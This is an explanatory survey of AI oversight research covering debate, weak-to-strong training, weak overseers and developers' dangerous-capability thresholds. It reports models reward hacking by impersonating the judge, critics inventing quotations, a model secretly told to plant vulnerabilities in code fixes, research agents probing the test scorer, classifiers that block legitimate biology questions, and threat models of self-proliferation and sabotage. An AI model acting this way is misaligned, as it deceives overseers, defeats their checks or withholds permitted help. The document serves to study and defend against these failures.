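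AI judges had mixed results in the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These results don't show that people are better suited to judging debates, because the larger models already knew most of the answers. They had little to learn, and in every debate a capable debater argued for the wrong side. In other tests, the researchers used instructions to give the models false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy with a false belief fell from 13% to 8% after debate, but a model that keeps a belief it was told to hold may just be following instructions.

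In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much debaters can sway human judges by exploiting cognitive biases. For each of four detective stories, one AI debater accused the guilty suspect and another accused an innocent one. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, using jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's later thinking. They sometimes rewrote the case against the guilty suspect and sometimes the case against the innocent one. Among 369 judges, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

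The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so ordinary debates would probably show a smaller effect. But training also selects whatever sways the judge, so this filtering imitates it reasonably well. The bigger difference from training is that only one side used the tricks. Two debaters trained against each other would both learn them, and the effects might partly cancel out.

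### Training on the verdicts

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model to win debates against copies of itself about stories the judge could not see, with each copy assigned an answer to defend. Judges of its debates became 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a model to win as a consultant brought no such improvement.

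The most informative training experiment so far is reported in Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. If six of the eight votes went to the solution, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

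Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth about as closely as they had at the start, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak.

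Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. Keeping accuracy from falling after its peak matters more in practice, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when the fall has started and so doesn't know when to stop training.

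The researchers got this result only after imposing limits of 50 to 150 words on critiques. In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. The researchers think that debate training with current models will probably lead players to fool the judge unless something restrains them. But a word limit also prevents an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

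Letting the solver reply to the critic helped when the judge was weak but made no difference when the judge was stronger. To weaken the judge, the researchers stopped it from reasoning before it answered and limited its answers to under 50 words. The critic then bluffed constantly, inventing quotations from the solution and accusing the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Verified quotations, like those in the story debates, would have exposed the invented ones. Letting the solver reply raised its accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply.

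Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with concurrent training runs by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver's accuracy also rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Some critics called a solution correct in their first speech and wrong in their last, when the solver could no longer answer. The solver kept improving even as the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, presumably because the judge was still slightly more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one when the critic attacked everything.

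Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training without changing any model. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and a weaker model scored the exchanges. The researchers then imitated training the solver by picking the highest-scoring solutions from random batches, and imitated training the critic by picking the most damaging critiques.

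On programming questions, picking solutions by the judge's score alone raised the scores but lowered the share of correct solutions. Adding a critic reversed this. Picking more damaging critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy. A round of replies improved accuracy on programming questions and grid puzzles but reduced it on proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

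Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic was no better than no critic, and concluded that solver and critic have to learn together. The two results may be compatible, because choosing the best of 10 or 20 attempts applies far less optimization pressure than a long training run, and a solver may need time to learn to get past a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment also suspects that a trained critic becomes useful only once the solver has learned to do this.

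Almost all of this work uses free-form debate, in which the players may argue however they like. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this format. The recursive protocols from the theory have been tested much less. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on QuALITY questions and found that the pair either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can find, and say that small scale is not the whole explanation. But their models had only about a billion parameters and had to handle passages thousands of words long, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that larger models would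 fail in the same way.

### Choosing between debate and a single critic

The figures below measure different things, so they can be compared only within a row. The figures for Kenton's 2026 study show the solver's accuracy, and the others describe the judge's.

| Study | Judge | Debaters | Task | Compared with | Result with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | People | People | Story questions | No debate | No significant gain |
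| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | People | Hidden stories | Consultancy | Significantly more accurate |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Weaker models | Models selected for persuasiveness | Hidden stories | No debate | 54% → 76% |
| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024 | Weaker models | Stronger models | Stories, mathematics, code, logic, images | Judge alone | Better with hidden text, otherwise mixed |
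| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | A model | Models trained by self-play | Hidden stories | Same debaters before training | Up 4 points |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Weaker models | A proposer and a critic free to agree | Code, logic, mathematics | Open consultancy | Up 2.5 to 10.9 points in five of eight tests |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | People | Claude Opus 4.5 | Science and technology | Same judges before the debate | 41.3% → 57.6% |
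| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Science and technology | Same judge before the debate | 84.8% → 90.4% |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, trained | Mathematics | Training without a critic | 72.6% → 74.7% |

A single critique is a better starting point than a debate for a developer who needs one verdict per task and has a reasonably capable judge. It takes less work and has done about as well. Before relying on it, the developer should use tasks with known answers to check whether the critic spots wrong solutions more often than the judge does alone. If it doesn't, further rounds are unlikely to help. The same tasks can show how often the judge accepts the critic's mistakes, which is a warning of how a dishonest critic could mislead the judge.

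A second side is worth adding when the judge has no time to read the documents that contain the evidence. A single adviser can mislead the judge by quoting selectively, but an opponent with the same documents can supply what was left out, provided that software checks the quotations. Allowing a reply to the critic also makes sense when the judge is weak or when training rewards the critic for winning, because both give the critic more to gain from inventing flaws. The Lean result is a reason to test first whether a second side helps on the task at hand.

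The case for an adversarial critic is stronger when the judge's verdicts will be used as a training signal, because solvers trained against a judge alone learned to fool it. The developer should train the critic alongside the solver, limit the length of the critic's speeches and keep checking the judge against known answers throughout training. For research plans or policy advice, those answers would have to come from a similar task that experts can mark, and nobody has yet shown that a judge who stays accurate on that task will also be accurate on the plans or advice.

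## Training a strong model on a weaker judge's labels

Critics and debate can make a judge more accurate, but some of its verdicts will still be wrong. Weak-to-strong generalisation is a technique that aims to train a strong model on these imperfect labels so that it does better than the judge. This could work because a large pretrained model may already know a lot about the task. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether a program does what the user asked. Training then only needs to get the model to use that representation, so the labels don't all have to be right.

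### Small models supervising large ones

Burns and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in 2023 by using a small language model in place of a human judge.

1. They trained the small model, the weak supervisor, on half of a dataset with correct labels.
2. The supervisor labelled the other half, mistakes included.
3. They trained a much larger model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. They trained the larger model separately on correct labels, to find its ceiling.

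"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" compared the three scores using performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling that the student closes. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

| Task | PGR from weak labels alone | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | An added "confidence loss" |
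| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to about 0.4 across small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling (predict which chatbot answer people preferred) | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the conversations |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, which had not been certain beforehand. Results were worst on reward modelling, the task RLHF depends on, and the researchers could not explain why. Training the student on the conversations first, without the preference labels, raised its performance gap recovered (PGR) by 0.1 to 0.2.

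In chess, the small supervisor trained a slightly larger model, which labelled puzzles for a larger one, and so on. This worked better than training the largest model directly on the small supervisor's labels, but it helped little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Training on labels from very weak supervisors made some chess students worse than the same model with no puzzle training.

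### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 statements about medicines as true or false and gets 200 wrong. If the mistakes are random, a student model can't tell from a statement whether its label will be wrong. It can best predict the labels by learning which statements are true and giving each label an 80% chance of being right, so its own answers could all be correct.

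Now suppose the supervisor overlooks the word "not" and mislabels all 200 statements that contain it. A student can match every label by learning the truth and reversing its answer whenever "not" appears. Under the same kind of loss used for reward models, this rule has an average loss of 0, compared with about 0.50 for a student that learns the truth and is 80% confident. Training therefore favours copying the supervisor's mistake, which leaves the student right only 80% of the time. Unlike in the first case, more labels would not help.

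Burns and colleagues saw the same contrast when they built simple classifiers on a model's internal features. The student barely improved on the supervisor when it could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, but it became much more accurate when they flipped the same number of labels at random instead. In a more extreme test, they added the supervisor's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?", and PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

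The main experiments fell between these extremes. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. But students often improved at first and then got worse, sometimes during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR on the language tasks by about 0.15, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

### Letting the student disagree

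On a yes-or-no task, a student can outperform its supervisor only by disagreeing with it. If the supervisor is right on 80 of 100 questions, and the student disagrees on 15 and is right on 12 of those and wrong on 3, the student scores 89. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. Without those assumptions, disagreement can lower the student's score, since the student may be wrong where the supervisor is right.

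The confidence loss encourages disagreement:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student, student's own rounded answer)

CE is cross-entropy, which is small when the student gives the target a high probability. The rounded answer is the student's current prediction converted to yes or no. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students, so the student learns what the task is before its own rounded answers carry much weight as targets.

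Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 70% chance of being true and the student gives it 10%. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 70%. With α at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 0%, or 17.5%, so the student can keep answering "false".

For the smallest supervisor and largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, and the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between supervisor and student was small, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It can also reinforce the student's own errors, since it rewards confidence whether or not the student is right. The rounding threshold was set so that half of each batch counted as "yes", which suited the balanced data but would suit the detection of rare events, such as malicious code, poorly.

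### From easy questions to hard ones

Another option, called easy-to-hard generalisation, is to train the model only on questions that people can answer reliably and hope that it extends what it learns to harder ones. This avoids giving the model wrong labels to copy, but the easy questions may not show what a good answer to a hard one looks like.

Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles, using Elo ratings to measure difficulty. The models often improved on puzzles well above their training range, up to a rating of about 1,500. On puzzles rated 2,000 or more, the training didn't help and sometimes made them slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well, though adding harder examples generally helped.

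### Labels from the model itself

If the student already knows the answers, it may not need a supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label its own training data. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for labels that fit together:

score = α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

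α is a weight. The search starts with a few random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being marked "true". It keeps changes that raise the score. To avoid getting stuck, it also keeps some that lower the score, but less often as the search goes on.

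A model fine-tuned on these labels scored 77.0% at checking maths solutions and 90.9% at spotting common misconceptions, about one point below models trained on correct labels. It scored 68.0% at judging which of two chatbot answers was better, compared with 65.5% after training on crowdsourced human labels. The researchers also tried a task that people are bad at, deciding which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60% of the time, and ICM was right about 80% of the time, the same as with correct labels.

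ICM can't find a preference that the model has no basis for predicting. When the researchers defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than random guessing.

Much of the gain may come from showing the model what kind of task it faces. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports that prompting a model with a few randomly labelled examples recovered 53–93% of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so the examples must have helped mainly by making the task clear. A high score on a benchmark where random labels help this much is therefore weak evidence that a method can draw out hidden knowledge.

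Real data can also contain patterns that stand out more than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with this problem. When they added a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost over ten percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. The methods were also about as confident on political value judgements as on maths, even though value judgements have no correct answer.

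Easy-to-hard training worked better in one case. A classifier trained only on simple number comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model's internal features, ranked a safe set of computer commands above a malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 67% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Combining easy labels with unsupervised methods helped somewhat but not reliably. The study did not cover fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, which may work better. Still, a developer with no correct labels would have no obvious way to notice that a supposed truth detector was detecting politics instead of truth.

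A few trusted labels might rule out the misleading pattern. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM and debate as ways of finding answers that fit together according to a pretrained model, and uses this coherence to guard against overfitting a small set of human labels. The labels would have to include cases where the misleading pattern gives the wrong answer, which is difficult to ensure if nobody knows what the pattern is.

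### Weak critics and weak overseers

A weak model's critiques might be more useful than its labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model criticise a stronger model's answers, which the stronger model then revised. On 60 competition maths problems, the weak model alone solved 40%, but its critiques raised the stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy on a single attempt rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 83.8% to 90.4%.

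Some of the benefit probably came from having a second try. On an instruction-following test, at least one of 16 attempts succeeded on 77.8% of tasks without critiques. The figure was still 88.0% with critiques chosen, where possible, because they had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. On the science questions, such critiques eliminated the gain. The experiment did not include revision without a critique, which would have separated the effect of a second try from the effect of the critiques.

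Jin and colleagues also trained the stronger model to answer as it would after reading a critique, but without seeing one. Average accuracy on science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct, so it requires known answers, which makes it poorly suited to the questions that most need oversight.

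Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use weak overseers to restrain a strong agent while it works, and leave its training alone. For each possible action, the system calculates:

score = agent's own rating − λ × (how differently the overseers rate this action and a safe default)

It takes the highest-scoring action, then adjusts the caution level λ. With a target of 5% harmful actions and a step size of 0.3, λ rises by 0.285 after a harmful action and falls by 0.015 after a harmless one. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, which pushes the long-run rate of harmful actions towards one in 20.

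The test used 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each, and about half the time it had secret instructions to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the fixes.

| Rule for choosing a fix | Fixes with a planted vulnerability | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal, safe fix | 0% | 12.0% |
| Overseers, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
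| Overseers, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Always the most thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |

Matching the targets is weak evidence that the overseers are good, because the adjustment rule would push towards the target even with poor ones. The number of issues solved is a better measure of their contribution. Choosing the thorough fix at random one time in 11, and the minimal fix otherwise, would also give a 5% vulnerability rate and solve about 13.5% of issues. Using the overseers solves only about two more issues in 300 than this random choice.

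The rule also requires information about whether each action was harmful, which Overman and Bayati acknowledge is often scarce or unreliable. They add that controlling a long-run average is a poor safeguard against rare catastrophes.

### AI agents search for better methods

Weak-to-strong training suits automated research because every idea can be scored by its PGR. For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chatbot preferences, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

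One method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines the label with the strong model's prediction. Suppose the weak label favors answer A and such labels are right 70% of the time, while the strong model gives B an 80% chance. The weight for B is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the weight for A is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the revised chance of B is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. The strong model trains on these revised labels, and its new predictions help revise them again.

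The 0.97 is probably too high, because agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some used this to pick lucky random seeds or work out individual test answers by changing one prediction at a time. New tasks were a fairer test. The best method also worked on maths and coding, but a second one failed on coding. When the researchers tried the label-revising method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained only half a point, which could have been noise.

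Methods found by agents can transfer to larger models in other settings. In later work, Anthropic had agents look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, and the best method against deception still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The agents were trying to improve scores on safety tests, so this work also depended on the tests measuring the right thing.

### From a small model to a human judge

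A small model's mistakes may be harder for a student to copy than a person's, and today's models have already been trained on plenty of human-level work on the tasks used in these experiments. Burns and colleagues checked the second concern by having AlexNet, an older image classifier, supervise an image model pretrained without labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, giving a PGR of about 0.42. So a student can surpass its supervisor without having seen labelled examples in pretraining.

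The first concern is harder to dismiss. PGR nearly vanished when the question included the supervisor's verdict, and a model that can predict human judgements well would be in a similar position. In the blog-post experiment, the people were worse judges than the model, but ICM succeeded there by ignoring their labels. The researchers also assume that a pretrained model has no long-term goals that would lead it to deceive its trainers. A model with such goals might match the labels during training and behave differently later.

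Better judges and better generalisation can both raise the student's accuracy. If a judge's labels are 60% accurate, the ceiling is 90% and the student recovers half the gap (a PGR of 0.5), it reaches 75%. Using a critic to raise label accuracy to 70% would bring the student to 80% if PGR stayed the same. But PGR could fall, because critics and debate remove the mistakes that a judge can recognise and may leave the persuasive ones, which are more systematic. A critic built from the same model as the student could also add the student's own errors to the labels.

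A developer who can get only a few hundred careful verdicts, from experts or long debates, might therefore do better to test the student on them than to train on them. The tests could show when the student has started to copy its supervisor's mistakes, and whether it has learned the intended concept at all.

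## Deciding which dangerous abilities to test and what result should trigger action

Developers need to test how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved, no matter how good the judges and the training are. A general-purpose model has too many abilities to test them all, so developers have to decide which ones matter, how much of each is too much, and what to do when a model reaches that level.

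Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) gave the founding argument for these tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Developers don't choose which abilities a model picks up in training, so a model could become good at designing weapons without anyone intending it. Developers therefore need to find out whether each new model could cause extreme harm and whether it is inclined to. Shevlane and colleagues used "extreme harm" to mean something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

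They expected a model's inclination to do harm to be harder to establish than its ability, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently when it has a real opportunity to do harm. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its training has failed. Developers who follow this rule don't have to estimate how likely misuse is, but they end up treating likely and far-fetched disasters alike.

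### Who causes the harm, and which step is hard

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and which of those steps an AI model would make easier. Suppose a criminal gang wants to shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. It has to find a flaw in the hospital's software, write a program that exploits it, spread through the network without setting off alarms, and collect the money. If the gang lacks people who can find flaws, a model that finds them would lead to more attacks, while a model that writes better ransom notes would change very little. The developer should therefore test how well the model finds flaws. The model can enable an attack without doing every step, because its user or hired helpers can do the rest.

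For biological and chemical weapons, the main obstacle depends on who is trying to make them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, describes two cases. In one, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, try to make a known kind of weapon. They lack most of the necessary expertise, so a model that explains and corrects their work could help them a great deal. In the other, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs tries to develop a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19. That team already has the knowledge the novices lack, but it doesn't have any of the few hundred specialists in the world who could lead the work, so the developer has to test whether the model could fill that role.

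Some threat models don't involve a malicious person. Shevlane and colleagues listed "self-proliferation", in which a model escapes its developer's computers, earns money and pays for more copies of itself. Anthropic's 2023 policy made a similar ability a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, the company made it a checkpoint for more testing instead, because it no longer thought the level it had originally set was dangerous enough to require those safeguards.

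Anthropic's 2026 policy focuses more on sabotage inside an AI company. A model that helps build its successor might change how people train the new model, or tamper with the evidence about its safety. This threshold depends on both what the model can do and what the company uses it for. A company could cross it by giving an existing model more access and less supervision, and a test of ability alone would not detect this.

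Automated AI research is indirectly dangerous. If models speed up the development of better models, every other dangerous ability arrives sooner and people have less time to prepare. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the extreme case, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help.

A list of threat models can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended monitoring models after release and designing new tests based on the results. Most companies have not promised to look for such dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies, and most scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks.

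### Ruling an ability out, and leaving a margin

A capability threshold is the level of ability, based on a threat model, at which a developer has said it will act. One success on a realistic task can show that a model has that level of ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or too few tools.

Developers can rule out a dangerous ability with a test that is much easier than the real task. If a model can't answer the textbook questions that any weapons project would raise, it is very unlikely to be able to guide a novice through the project. But passing the test doesn't show that the model could do so, since many biology students could pass it and still be no help to a weapons programme. A pass means only that the developer can no longer use this test to rule out the ability.

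In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. If the company can't make that case, it must add safeguards, even if nobody has shown that the model has the dangerous ability.

The score that triggers action should be well below the score at which a model becomes dangerous, because tests take time and models improve between them. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it completes 60% of some set of tasks. If scores can rise by 20 points before the next round of tests, and users might add another 10 points by finding better prompts and tools, the developer should act at 30%. Developers can also test weaker models, or the same model at intervals during training, to see how fast an ability is growing. Shevlane and colleagues warned that some abilities appear only at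 larger scale, so a steady trend in small models does not reliably predict what a larger model can do.

Anthropic's 2023 policy set its margin in terms of effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods. It called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that passed the tests should still be safe after a sixfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, the buffer lasts about ten months. If progress is twice as fast, so that effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, it lasts about five. In 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed figure with informal estimates, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set a precise one. It also lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because teams had too little time to improve their tests under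 the shorter one.

### Thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets a "High" and a "Critical" level for each danger it tracks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, calls its thresholds critical capability levels and uses tests designed to give warning before a model reaches one.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
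|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps people with basic training make known weapons; replaces scarce experts in developing new ones | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts develop highly dangerous new ones | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
| Cyberattack | No separate threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
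| Autonomous action | Could plausibly commit sabotage in a role with wide access | A subject for research, with no threshold | Exploratory levels for a model's ability to undermine human control |
| AI research | Replaces all research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong engineer. Critical: full automation, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or automates any AI research team at similar cost |
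| Main response | Safeguards and security plans that vary by threshold, with published risk reports | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Stronger security, and a case that the risk is acceptable before release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse decisions | Internal governance bodies |

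The companies agree on biological weapons and automated research but differ on cyberattacks. Commenting on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Risk Report*) called it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threat models, even if a cyberattack alone might not be catastrophic enough to qualify. The omission matters because a company can have cyber safeguards without a threshold that requires them.

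The thresholds for AI research are hard to compare. A company whose pace of progress had doubled could have crossed Anthropic's threshold and still been well short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a fivefold speed-up unless the company has fully automated the work. A company could reach OpenAI's High level much earlier than either.

Each company makes its own final decisions. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive each risk report after the executives have approved it. The trust helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must give their own approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks.

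### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The relevant threshold was the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule the ability out as it had for earlier models. It ruled the ability out for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, and kept that model under the lower standard.

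The safeguards included separate models, called classifiers, that block answers about such weapons, and tighter security for the files that contain the model. Waiting for proof would have left the model less protected during longer tests, and a mistake could have been irreversible. Classifiers sometimes block legitimate biology questions, but Anthropic could loosen them later if the tests were reassuring. This is the clearest case of a threshold changing how a company released a model.

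Anthropic had narrowed the security standard eight days earlier, so that it no longer had to protect the model against sophisticated insiders, including employees working under pressure from a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a way around the filters than from theft by one of a few employees. That reasoning follows from the threat model, but Anthropic still relaxed one of the requirements just before it had to meet them.

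### A moving threshold for automated research

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted that conclusion but not the evidence for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR found that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially, and so create some of the same danger, long before it automated the work completely.

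METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field. METR's agreement was reassuring about Opus 4.6, but the review also showed that Anthropic had concluded the model lacked an ability on grounds that an informed reviewer found inadequate.

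In July, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research. A model now crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. The pace counts as doubled only if it is twice both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it achieved before AI contributed much.

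The July change settled whether the threshold is met when AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down. Suppose easy discoveries had run out, so that progress without AI would have fallen to half its old rate, and AI brings it back to the old rate. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold. It argued that progress would stay steady if the slowdown kept cancelling out the speed-up, whereas the threshold was meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a sensible reading of the threat model, though it assumes that the two effects will stay in balance. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

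Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of overall progress, which requires algorithms to improve at more than twice their usual rate if growth in computing power doesn't change. In an example in the policy, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate makes that 81-fold. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* had proposed treating a threefold acceleration of software progress as the point of danger and a twofold acceleration as the early warning. On these figures, Anthropic's threshold is reached only at Forethought's point of danger.

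Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) used the revised threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code added to its main products. It judged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The models had reached the top of the scale on its clearest tests, so those tests no longer registered improvements and could not rule the ability out.

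The version of the report that METR saw was less definite. It gave a central estimate just under two and added that exceeding two "seems plausible", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

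METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But a policy that asks the developer to say whether a model has crossed a threshold is hard to apply here, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

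A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how large that uncertainty is. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. As Brinsa reports, one composite of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI by October, though it had let Anthropic redact much of its evidence before publication.

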